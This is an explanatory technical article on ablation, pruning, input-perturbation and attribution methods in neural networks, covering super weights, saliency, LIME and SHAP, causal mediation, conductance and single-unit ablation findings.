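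Training the model after zeroing the outliers recovered most of the lost performance. When the researchers zeroed both outliers in BERT-base after fine-tuning, the score fell by 44.1 points on a sentence-similarity task and 32.3 on a grammar task. When they zeroed the outliers before fine-tuning, the losses were 1.6 and 2.9 points. Retraining without the dominant GloVe dimensions had a similar result.

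### Super weights

A single weight can do similar damage. In Llama-7B, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one that connects neuron 7003 of an early MLP layer to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream. They call it a super weight. Zeroing it did far more harm than zeroing 7,000 other large weights, some of them larger:

| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
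|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight zeroed, large activation restored | 50.09% | 721 |

Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

Each coordinate of an MLP layer's output is a sum over neurons, so a neuron with a very large activation and a large weight into that coordinate can dominate the sum. Yu and colleagues locate super weights by looking for a layer where both the MLP's neuron activations and its output spike. The resulting output value is a massive activation. In Llama-2-7B, the super weight writes to dimension 2533, one of the two dimensions where Sun and colleagues found massive activations.

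In the last row of the table, the researchers zeroed the super weight but restored the massive activation. By their calculation, this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The true figure may be lower, because on two of the seven tasks the restored model's score matches the intact model's to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. On the other five, the recovery averages about 31%. Either way, most of the damage remained, probably because the super weight acts at every token, while the massive activation occurs at very few.

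In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test at the published coordinates in five models. Perplexity rose from 13.09 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B and from 9.48 to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini, and became infinite in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 texts tested, so the effect doesn't depend on an unusual input.

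Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in the MLP output matrices of five newer or smaller models, found no measurable effect, and concluded that super weights aren't universal. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they chose the weights by size alone, and Yu and colleagues had already found that size is a poor guide. Showing that these models have no super weights would require a search for activation spikes.

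Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on Ceramic AI's website, ran such a search on mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. All the models had activation spikes, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text when Wesel zeroed the suspected weights. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already reported that removing very few experts does outsized damage. Wesel found Qwen3-MoE's critical weights in three of these experts, so breaking the model didn't require removing whole experts.

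### Why a weight that is safe to prune can be informative

Pruning removes weights to make a network smaller. The simplest rule is to delete the smallest weights first, and researchers questioned it long before super weights. Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined the saliency of a weight as the change in training error from deleting it. This is the ablation effect of a weight. Measuring it separately for each of their network's roughly 2,600 parameters was too slow, so they estimated it from a Taylor series. If each weight $u_k$ changes by $\delta u_k$, the error changes by

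$$\delta E = \sum_k g_k\,\delta u_k + \tfrac12\sum_k h_{kk}\,\delta u_k^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{k\neq l} h_{kl}\,\delta u_k\,\delta u_l + \dots,$$

where $g_k$ is a first derivative of the error and $h_{kl}$ a second derivative.

Three approximations reduce this to one term per weight. The first sum vanishes if training has reached a minimum, because all the first derivatives are then zero. Le Cun and colleagues also ignore the interactions between weights in the third sum, and everything of higher order. Deleting weight $k$ changes it by $-u_k$, so its saliency is

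$$s_k = \tfrac12 h_{kk}u_k^2.$$

A weight of 0.1 with a second derivative of 400 has a saliency of 2. A weight of 1 with a second derivative of 2 has a saliency of 1, so the smaller weight is more important.

The first-derivative term is also the basis of the gradient estimate for activations. For a unit that affects the loss $L$ only through its outgoing weights,

$$h_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \sum_k a_{ki}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ki}}.$$

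At a training minimum, the right-hand side averages to zero over the training data, so a plain average of the activation times the gradient of the loss would be zero for every such unit, whether or not the unit is useful. The estimate can still be informative on individual inputs, or for a measure other than the training loss.

Le Cun and colleagues tested their method on a network that recognized handwritten digits. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights. The sum of the saliencies predicted the rise well until they had deleted about 30% of the parameters, after which interactions and higher-order terms became too large to ignore. When they retrained the network, they could delete 60% of the parameters with almost no change in performance.

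Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, include the interactions and let the other weights adjust. If $H$ is the full table of second derivatives, the saliency of weight $q$ becomes

$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}.$$

Suppose that two weights both equal 1, that each has a second derivative of 1, and that their interaction term is 0.9. Deleting one while holding the other fixed raises the error by 0.5. If the other can rise to 1.9 to compensate, the error increases by only 0.095. The deleted weight contributed to reducing the error, but the other weight can replace most of that contribution. Fixed and refitted readouts give different results for the same reason.

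Hassibi and Stork also trained a nine-weight network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In their main example, deleting either the smallest weight or the one Optimal Brain Damage selected left a network that couldn't solve the problem even after more training. Their own method deleted a different weight and kept the error at zero.

A weight can also be safe to prune even when the activation it multiplies is informative. If the weight from $h_3$ to $y$ were 0, both its saliency and the ablation effect of $h_3$ would be zero. But when $x_2$ isn't negative, $h_3$ would still equal $x_2 + 1$, which is enough to recover $x_2$ exactly. Saliency measures whether the network uses a connection for the chosen error, not what an unused activation encodes.

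Later pruning methods combine weights and activations. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* presents one such method, Wanda, which works without retraining or second derivatives.

*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks? (2026)* zeroes the largest weights of an image classifier and then retrains it. Blocking the gradients isn't enough to keep those weights at zero, because Adam, a common training algorithm, also uses a running average of earlier gradients and can move a weight whose current gradient is zero. The method therefore resets those weights to zero after every update.

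### Lesions of whole weight matrices

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed much larger groups of weights in five language models of about a billion parameters. Each lesion zeroed either all the weights of one matrix in one layer or a random 25%, 50% or 75% of them. The query and key matrices determine which positions an attention layer draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves. The gate and up matrices compute the MLP neurons, and the down matrix holds their outgoing weights.

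The researchers made 2,528 lesions, collected 112,426 outputs, and used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check them for 21 symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after MLP lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions. MLP lesions more often led to unclear meaning and stock phrases, while attention lesions did more harm to fluency and the sound structure of words. Lesions in roughly the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect.

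Roll and colleagues also found that query and key lesions had similar effects, as did value and output lesions. Some of this similarity is guaranteed. Because these matrices have no biases in the models studied, zeroing all of the value or output weights makes the attention layer's output zero. Zeroing all of the query or key weights makes every attention score zero, which spreads attention evenly over the available positions. A complete lesion of the gate, up or down matrix likewise makes the MLP layer's output zero, so the finding that down-matrix lesions caused the most symptoms must come from the partial lesions.

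Partial lesions have no simple equivalent in unit ablation. Zeroing a random 25% of the down matrix's weights weakens every neuron's output rather than removing a quarter of the neurons. It shrinks the layer's output by 25% on average and adds random error.

As a control, the researchers replaced weights with their mean instead of zero and got similar results. This is a weaker check than replacing activations with their means, because weights in such matrices usually average close to zero, so replacing them with their mean is nearly the same as zeroing them.

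In a model with 7 billion parameters, lesions to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. This seems hard to reconcile with super weights, since zeroing a whole down matrix would zero any super weight in it. The tests at this size were limited and may have missed the critical layer, or the model may not have had a super weight. The symptom checklist would be too coarse for scoring single dimensions, which usually have much smaller effects than a whole matrix.

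### Choosing an intervention

Activation ablation is well suited to measuring what a unit contributes on particular inputs or tokens, and it is the only option when the replacement value has to vary with the input. Zeroing a neuron on every input gives the same result as zeroing its outgoing weights, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

A weight edit is the natural choice for a permanent change. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations (2025)* uses one to remove the color red from a small network that encodes colors. The method first trains the network to keep other colors out of one hidden dimension, so that the edit doesn't damage them too. It then zeroes the weights into and out of that dimension.

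Only a weight edit can isolate a single connection. Ablating neuron 7003 in Llama-7B would cut all 4,096 of its outgoing weights, including the super weight. This would presumably show that the neuron is critical, but we would have to zero the super weight alone to find out that losing that one connection is enough to break the model.

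## Perturbing the input instead of a hidden dimension

Input perturbation changes only what goes into a network, whereas ablations and weight edits change the computation inside it. An experimenter runs the network on an input, removes or covers one part, such as a word or an image patch, runs the network again, and subtracts the new output from the old one. Repeating this for each part gives each one a score. This method is called occlusion, and Li and colleagues' scores for deleted words are an example.

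In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a photo of a Pomeranian and a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball". This showed that the network was using the dog itself and not only its surroundings.

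They also tracked the activity of the most active channel in a late layer. In a photo of a car, that channel responded to text on the car, but covering a wheel had the largest effect on the label. In another photo, it responded to faces, while the label depended on a dog. There are only three such examples, and they were chosen, but they fit the earlier finding that a large activation does not necessarily have a large effect.

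### LIME and SHAP

Removing one part at a time can miss parts that carry similar information. If a review includes both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting either word alone may not change the model's output. LIME and SHAP address this by combining the results of many runs with different parts missing.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works as follows:

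1. Divide the input into parts, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output from the parts present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

Write $z'$ for a list of ones and zeros marking which parts a copy $z$ contains, $f(z)$ for the model's output and $\pi(z)$ for the copy's weight. The fit chooses coefficients $w$ that minimize

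$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2,$$

with a limit on how many can be nonzero. Each coefficient is the score of one part.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the dataset, which its accuracy didn't reveal.

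LIME can fail when a linear formula fits the model poorly even close to the original input, or when the input is split into the wrong kind of parts. For example, a model might label photos "retro" because they are sepia, and no selection of patches would explain that label.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods explain an output as a constant plus a score for each part of the input that is present. Their method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. They prove that no other scores of this form meet three conditions: the constant and the scores add up to the output, an absent part scores zero, and a part's score never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

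Exact Shapley values require every subset of parts, which for 20 words means more than a million runs. Kernel SHAP estimates them from a sample, using LIME's regression with different weights. A copy with $s$ of $M$ parts present has the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

For a ten-word input, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a copy that keeps one word or nine, but only 0.0014 to a copy that keeps five. Nearly empty copies therefore get as much weight as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives them little weight because they are far from the original.

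The result depends on what replaces the removed part of the input, just as it does when removing a hidden dimension. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, found that an all-black replacement image gave dark pixels too little credit, since replacing black with black changes nothing. Averaging the results over 1,000 training images used as replacements largely avoided this.

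They also explained a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex mattered most. When they compared him with other older men, his sex no longer mattered and his physical activity mattered much more. Both comparisons are valid, but each explains how his prediction differs from that of a different group.

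### Total, direct and indirect effects

An input can influence the output along several paths, and occlusion measures only their combined effect. In the three-unit network, the input $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$ gives an output of 3. Setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers $h_2$ from 3 to 2 and $h_3$ from 2 to 1, so the output is still $4 - 2 + 1 = 3$. The total effect of $x_2$ is zero, although it feeds two hidden units whose ablation effects are −3 and 2.

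We can separate the paths by keeping the input unchanged and setting one hidden unit to the value it would have if $x_2$ were 0. Setting $h_3$ to 1 lowers the output to 2, an effect of 1. Setting $h_2$ to 2 raises the output to 4, an effect of −1, so the two effects cancel. Zeroing $h_2$ has a larger effect, −3, because it also removes $x_1$'s contribution to $h_2$.

Causal mediation analysis, which comes from statistics, gives these quantities general definitions. Its standard example is a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which in turn affects their health. The aspirin is a mediator, a variable that carries part of the drug's effect. In a network, a hidden unit can be the mediator. Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the altered one and $z(x)$ the mediator's value on $x$. With the intact output first, as in the ablation effect, the definitions are:

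$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= y(x) - y(x')\\
\text{indirect effect} &= y(x) - y\big(x;\ z \leftarrow z(x')\big)\\
\text{direct effect} &= y(x) - y\big(x';\ z \leftarrow z(x)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The direct effect is the change in the output when the input changes but the mediator keeps its original value. If $x_2$ becomes 0 while $h_3$ stays at 2, the output is $4 - 2 + 2 = 4$, so the direct effect is −1. Adding the indirect effect of 1 gives a total effect of 0.

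In a nonlinear network, the indirect and direct effects don't always add up to the total effect. Suppose that two hidden units both equal $x$ and that the output is the larger of them. Lowering $x$ from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the total effect is 1. Lowering only one unit to 0 leaves the output at 1, so the indirect effect through that unit is zero. Lowering $x$ while holding that unit at 1 also leaves the output at 1, so the direct effect is zero too.

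The indirect effect is an ablation effect in which the replacement value comes from a counterfactual input. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal research on networks, uses the term more broadly and allows any replacement value, including zero and the mean. In that sense, every single-dimension ablation measures an indirect effect. But the effect of zeroing a unit isn't part of the total effect of changing an input unless some change to that input would bring the unit to zero.

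### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to single neurons in language models. They measured gender bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against a stereotype divided by that of the pronoun that fits it. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They expressed effects as relative changes from the original ratio, so the total effect was $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 93.

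To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the text but set the neuron's activation at that position to the value it has when the word is "man". They did this with 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. In GPT-2 small, replacing the activations of the top 4% of neurons had as large an effect as replacing all of them, and 57% of that top 4% were in the embedding or the first layer.

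This concentration in early layers is partly a result of how the test works. Replacing the entire embedding of "nurse" is the same as changing the word, so it must produce the total effect. By the later layers, attention has already copied some information about the word to the end of the sentence, and replacing the representation at the word's own position doesn't change that copy.

The effects of single neurons added up to far less than their joint effect:

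| Model | Sum of single-neuron effects | All neurons together |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 6.8 | 130.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 |

Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons amplify one another. Much of the gap could instead come from measuring a ratio, because separate influences on a ratio multiply. If 1,000 neurons each independently raised the ratio by 0.474%, together they would multiply it by about 113, an effect of 112, but their separate effects would add up to only 4.7. These totals are close to the figures for GPT-2 small.

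The results for attention heads fit this explanation. On the dataset used for them, the total effects were only about 0.1 to 1, where multiplying and adding give more similar results, and the sum of the separate effects was within 12% of the joint effect. However, Vig and colleagues report that their findings are robust to other measures, so the ratio may not explain the whole gap.

Mueller and colleagues credit this research with popularizing causal studies of a model's internal parts. Later papers have tried to find neurons with a more specific role in gender bias. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) distinguishes "gender neurons", which respond to words such as "nurse", from "general neurons", which contribute to the bias but also support ordinary tasks. Ablating a general neuron could reduce bias but also damage the model. *Neuron-Level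 Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) looks for feminine, masculine and neutral neurons, then deactivates them to test whether the model can rewrite a sentence in the intended form without changing its meaning.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) applies the same framework to reward models, which score other models' answers and can favor an answer for its format. It treats the ordinary score as a total effect and tries to remove the part due to format by intervening on neurons. It uses a controlled direct effect, which holds the mediator at a chosen value rather than its original one.

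### Conductance

Conductance divides the effect of an input among the hidden units it passes through. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, built it on integrated gradients, moving the network's input in a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$. For an output $F$ and a hidden unit $h$, the conductance is

$$\mathrm{Cond}_h(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

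with both derivatives taken at $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. The first is the rate at which the output changes with the unit, and the second is the rate at which the unit changes with input $i$. Their product covers only the influence that passes through $h$.

With a baseline of (0, 0), the three-unit network starts with activations of 0, 0 and 1 and an output of 1. Moving to $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$ gives:

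| Input | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Through $h_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conductance of the unit | 4 | −3 | 1 | 2 |

The conductances add up to 2, which equals the output's rise from 1 to 3. This equality, called completeness, holds for any hidden layer that all of the input's influence passes through. The row for $x_2$ contains the two canceling effects that occlusion missed. Unit $h_3$ has a conductance of 1 but a zero-ablation effect of 2, because its bias already sets it to 1 when both inputs are 0.

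In this network, conductance equals the effect of setting each unit to its baseline activation, but nonlinear later steps can make the two differ. Suppose two units both equal $x$, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. At $x = 1$, zeroing either unit leaves the output at 1, so both ablation effects are zero. As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the output rises only until each unit reaches 0.5, so each has a conductance of 0.5. Completeness ensures that the units' conductances add up to the whole change in output, but removing a unit can change the output by a different amount than its conductance.

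Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with ablation in an image classifier and a sentiment classifier, using 100 inputs for each and ablating one filter (channel) at a time. The table gives the correlation between each score and the measured ablation effect. Internal influence is an earlier method that averages the gradient along the path without multiplying it by the change in the unit.

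| Score | Image classifier | Sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

They call the high correlation of gradient × activation "artifactual", because ablating one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient. That objection is fair if ablation only stands in for some other notion of importance, but gradient × activation was still better at predicting ablation effects. The comparison is also rough because, in the image classifier, they tested each method on its own ten highest-ranked filters, so the correlations come from different filters.

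Removing an average of 3.7 of the image classifier's 5,484 filters, chosen by conductance, was enough to change the predicted label. Dhamdhere and colleagues also trained new classifiers on a few selected filters. With five filters, accuracy was 69% when they were chosen by conductance and 57% when they were chosen by gradient × activation. With 20 filters, the accuracies were closer, at 88% and 84%.

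Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that the formula simplifies to

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

which no longer requires a separate calculation for each input. They then tested it on group ablations in a network that reads handwritten digits. They took the 10% of neurons whose activations were furthest from baseline, reset them all to baseline, and compared the change in output with the sum of the scores. In the two layers they tested, the average error was 458 and 256 for conductance, and 457 and 255 for the gradient times the distance from baseline. Conductance was no better than the single gradient even when many neurons were removed together, though Shrikumar and colleagues warn against assuming the same result elsewhere.

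### Words, patches and coordinates

The biggest practical advantage of perturbing inputs is that people already know what a word or an image patch means. Anyone who sees that "Posting" drives a prediction about religion can tell that something is wrong. A reader can't interpret a high score for dimension 308 without further research into what the dimension responds to, and the dimension may not correspond to any single feature. Occluding the input one part at a time also takes less computation when there are few parts. A 100-word text needs only 100 altered runs, far fewer than one for every neuron in a language model. However, a word's score doesn't show where in the network the word has its effect.

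Either kind of score is hard to check in a trained network because nobody knows what the correct score is. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting the weights of small networks by hand. One task was to decide whether a string of letters contains any of the pairs "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", where the second letter can appear anywhere after the first. Hao built two networks that solve this task perfectly, one that counts letters and pairs and one that moves between states as it reads.

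Occlusion, which here replaced a letter's vector with zeros, made different mistakes in the two networks. In the string "aacb", the counting network needs an "a" and the "b". Removing either "a" leaves the other to form the pair, so both scored zero. In the other network, a vector of zeros resets the state, erasing everything read so far. Occluding the "c" in "acb" therefore leaves only the "b", which changes the answer from true to false and gives the irrelevant "c" a nonzero score.

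The two networks give the same answer for every valid string, so the difference comes from the zero vector, which isn't a letter. Deleting the letter would have avoided the problem, because the shorter string is still valid and both networks classify it correctly.

Hao then removed the highest-scoring letter again and again until no pair remained. A better method should need fewer removals:

| Method | Share of string removed, counting network | Share of string removed, state network |
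|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Random | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Integrated gradients were nearly ideal for one network and nearly useless for the other. Occlusion was never the worst, but all five methods Hao tested made errors on at least some of the networks. Trained networks may not compute in either of these ways, so the ranking may not apply to them. Hao's results do show that a method can work well on one network and fail on another that behaves identically.

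### Inputs the model has never met

Deleting words from a sentence can produce text unlike anything in the training data, just as zeroing a hidden unit can produce an impossible combination of activations. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much this matters for seven language models. They kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They counted how often keeping the top-ranked tokens preserved more of the prediction than keeping a random 20%.

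For Llama-3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the tokens with the most attention beat 86.4% of random selections when tokens were deleted but only 42.6% when they were replaced. For Qwen, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, the choice between deletion and replacement changed whether the attention scores met the threshold for positive evidence. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher figure, probably because deleting most of a long text damages it badly.

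The random selections were essential, since the chosen tokens did worse than random ones in 18 of 56 deletion tests. In a related test on the reasoning steps of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the highest-ranked steps gave a raw score of 0.86 out of 1 on a sentiment task, yet only 20% of random removals did less damage. A large drop is weak evidence if removing almost anything causes one, which is also a reason to compare hidden ablations with random ones of the same size.

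Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identify another source of unfairness. In an existing test, each word's chance of being kept equals its score. A method whose scores average 0.8 keeps four times as many words as one whose scores average 0.2, and can look better just because of this. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. With this correction, no method was consistently best at finding words sufficient to preserve the output of Llama and Mistral models.

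Huang and Chan also ran the tests in two ways. Letting attention change with the altered text measures a total effect, while freezing it at its original pattern measures a direct effect, with the attention pattern as the mediator.

Language models add a difficulty that Hao's networks didn't have. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model may ignore its input and answer from knowledge stored in its weights, so deleting words changes little. It may also refuse to answer because the altered text looks strange, which would overstate the deleted word's contribution. In the first case, the small effect correctly shows that the model didn't need the word, but not whether the model ignored it or used it and could do without it.

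*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes that an attribution counts as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions that also occurred during the model's training. Masking words would qualify for a model trained on masked text. By the same standard, zeroing a hidden unit is easier to justify in a network trained with dropout, which randomly sets some units to zero during training.

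Other papers check whether the altered activations still look normal. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) blends a layer's activations with those from a prompt with the gender reversed, and reports a cosine similarity of at least 0.9984 as evidence that the result is realistic. This evidence is limited because a very large coordinate can dominate a cosine similarity, as in XLNet, so the other coordinates could be far from normal without lowering it much.

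## What single-unit ablation has found in trained networks

Suppose a language model scores 80% on both an arithmetic test and a grammar test. Removing unit A lowers its arithmetic score to 50% and its grammar score to 79%, while removing unit B lowers both scores to zero. Unit B has the larger effect on arithmetic, but the result for unit A is more informative about arithmetic in particular, because the grammar score barely changes.

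*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* distinguishes two properties that matter here. Units are necessary for a task if removing them does more harm than removing the same number of random units. They are specific to the task if the harm falls mainly on that task. The paper measures necessity as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without random units} - \text{accuracy without the chosen units}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

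If removing a random unit leaves arithmetic at 79%, the necessity is 0.36 for unit A and 0.99 for unit B. Both are necessary to some degree, but only A is specific.

### Memorizing and generalizing networks

Morcos and colleagues studied three image classifiers: a small network with two hidden layers for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (photos in 1,000 classes). They shuffled some of the training labels, and a network can learn shuffled labels only by memorizing them. They zeroed more and more units in random order and plotted the accuracy on the training images. In the two larger networks, they zeroed channels only in the last three layers.

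As units were removed, accuracy fell sooner in the networks that had memorized shuffled labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images with unshuffled labels, the five that did best on new images withstood more removals than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

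Morcos and colleagues argue that memorizing uses more of a network's capacity, so a random set of removed units is more likely to include something the network relies on. That is plausible, but the curves describe random groups of units, so they don't show that any particular unit is necessary, and they don't measure specificity.

Dropout, which trains a network to work with units missing, did not fully prevent this dependence. Morcos and colleagues tested dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30% on MNIST. The networks lost little accuracy until the share of removed units exceeded the rate used in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels.

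Their explanation is that a network can withstand dropout during training by storing a few copies of the same information. If it stores three copies of everything it has memorized, removing a random 20% of units destroys all three copies of a given item less than 1% of the time, but removing 70% does so 34% of the time. Dropout doesn't encourage more copies than the network needed during training. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values using averages over a batch of training examples, did make the CIFAR-10 networks more robust.

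### Selective units and damage to single classes

Some units respond mainly to one class, and it is tempting to assume that these matter most. To test this, Morcos and colleagues computed each unit's selectivity,

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favorite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average on all the others. A unit that is active only for cats scores 1, and one that treats all classes alike scores 0. They then removed each unit and measured the rise in loss on test images.

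The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095 in the MNIST network, and many highly selective units had hardly any effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), a summary for general readers, describes "cat neurons" as easier to interpret but no more important than confusing ones.

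Later the same year, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured the damage class by class. One of the networks tested was AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10%, though removing any single unit there lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%.

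Zhou and colleagues point out that these results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. Every class has the same number of test images, so the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the class drops. If the figures are percentage points, a 23-point drop in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, while a half-point drop in every class lowers it by 0.5 points. Removing a selective unit can therefore reduce overall accuracy less than removing a less selective one, even though it does far more damage to one class. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the more selective a unit was, the smaller the overall drop tended to be when it was removed, and the larger the drop in the worst-affected class.

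The averaging argument is less convincing for the two correlations above, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes. Losing one class completely would lower overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points, which would be easy to notice. Something else must keep the damage from removing selective units small in those networks, such as other units carrying the same information.

Looking for the worst-affected class also makes false positives more likely. Suppose that removing an irrelevant unit makes, on average, eight of a class's 200 predictions newly wrong and eight newly right. A class's accuracy would typically change by about 2 points, and the worst of 365 classes would lose about 6 by chance. A 10-point drop in the worst-affected class is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though chance is unlikely to explain a 50-point drop. The affected classes also made sense, since removing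 the waterfall unit mainly harmed predictions for waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

Zhou and colleagues ran two controls that account for chance better than any threshold. In the first, they rotated a layer's activations at random, zeroed one of the new coordinates and rotated the result back. Removing a random direction in this way reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing a real unit did. In the second, they removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing ten units this way lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40% on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. Together with the class-by-class results, these controls are good evidence that many units are both necessary and fairly specific.

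Adding dropout to the last convolutional layer greatly reduced the damage to individual classes from removing single units in that layer, but removing single units in the layer before it became more damaging. This fits the idea that the network stores copies of the same information in several units, which protects it against losing one unit but not against losing most of them.

### A network with 20 units in its first layer

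Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a much smaller MNIST network, with 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. The intact network classified 94.6% of digits correctly. Removing single units from the first layer had widely varying effects:

| Unit removed | Drop in overall accuracy | Main effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
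| 12 | 44.5 points | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 points | 5 gains 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 points | Mainly affects 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 points | Mainly affects 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 points | None stands out |

Unit 12 is necessary for several digits, while unit 19 is nearly specific to the digit 1. Because 1s make up about 11% of the test images, removing unit 19 could hardly have lowered overall accuracy more than it did. A ranking of the two units by overall accuracy therefore depends more on how many digits need each unit than on how strongly any one digit needs it.

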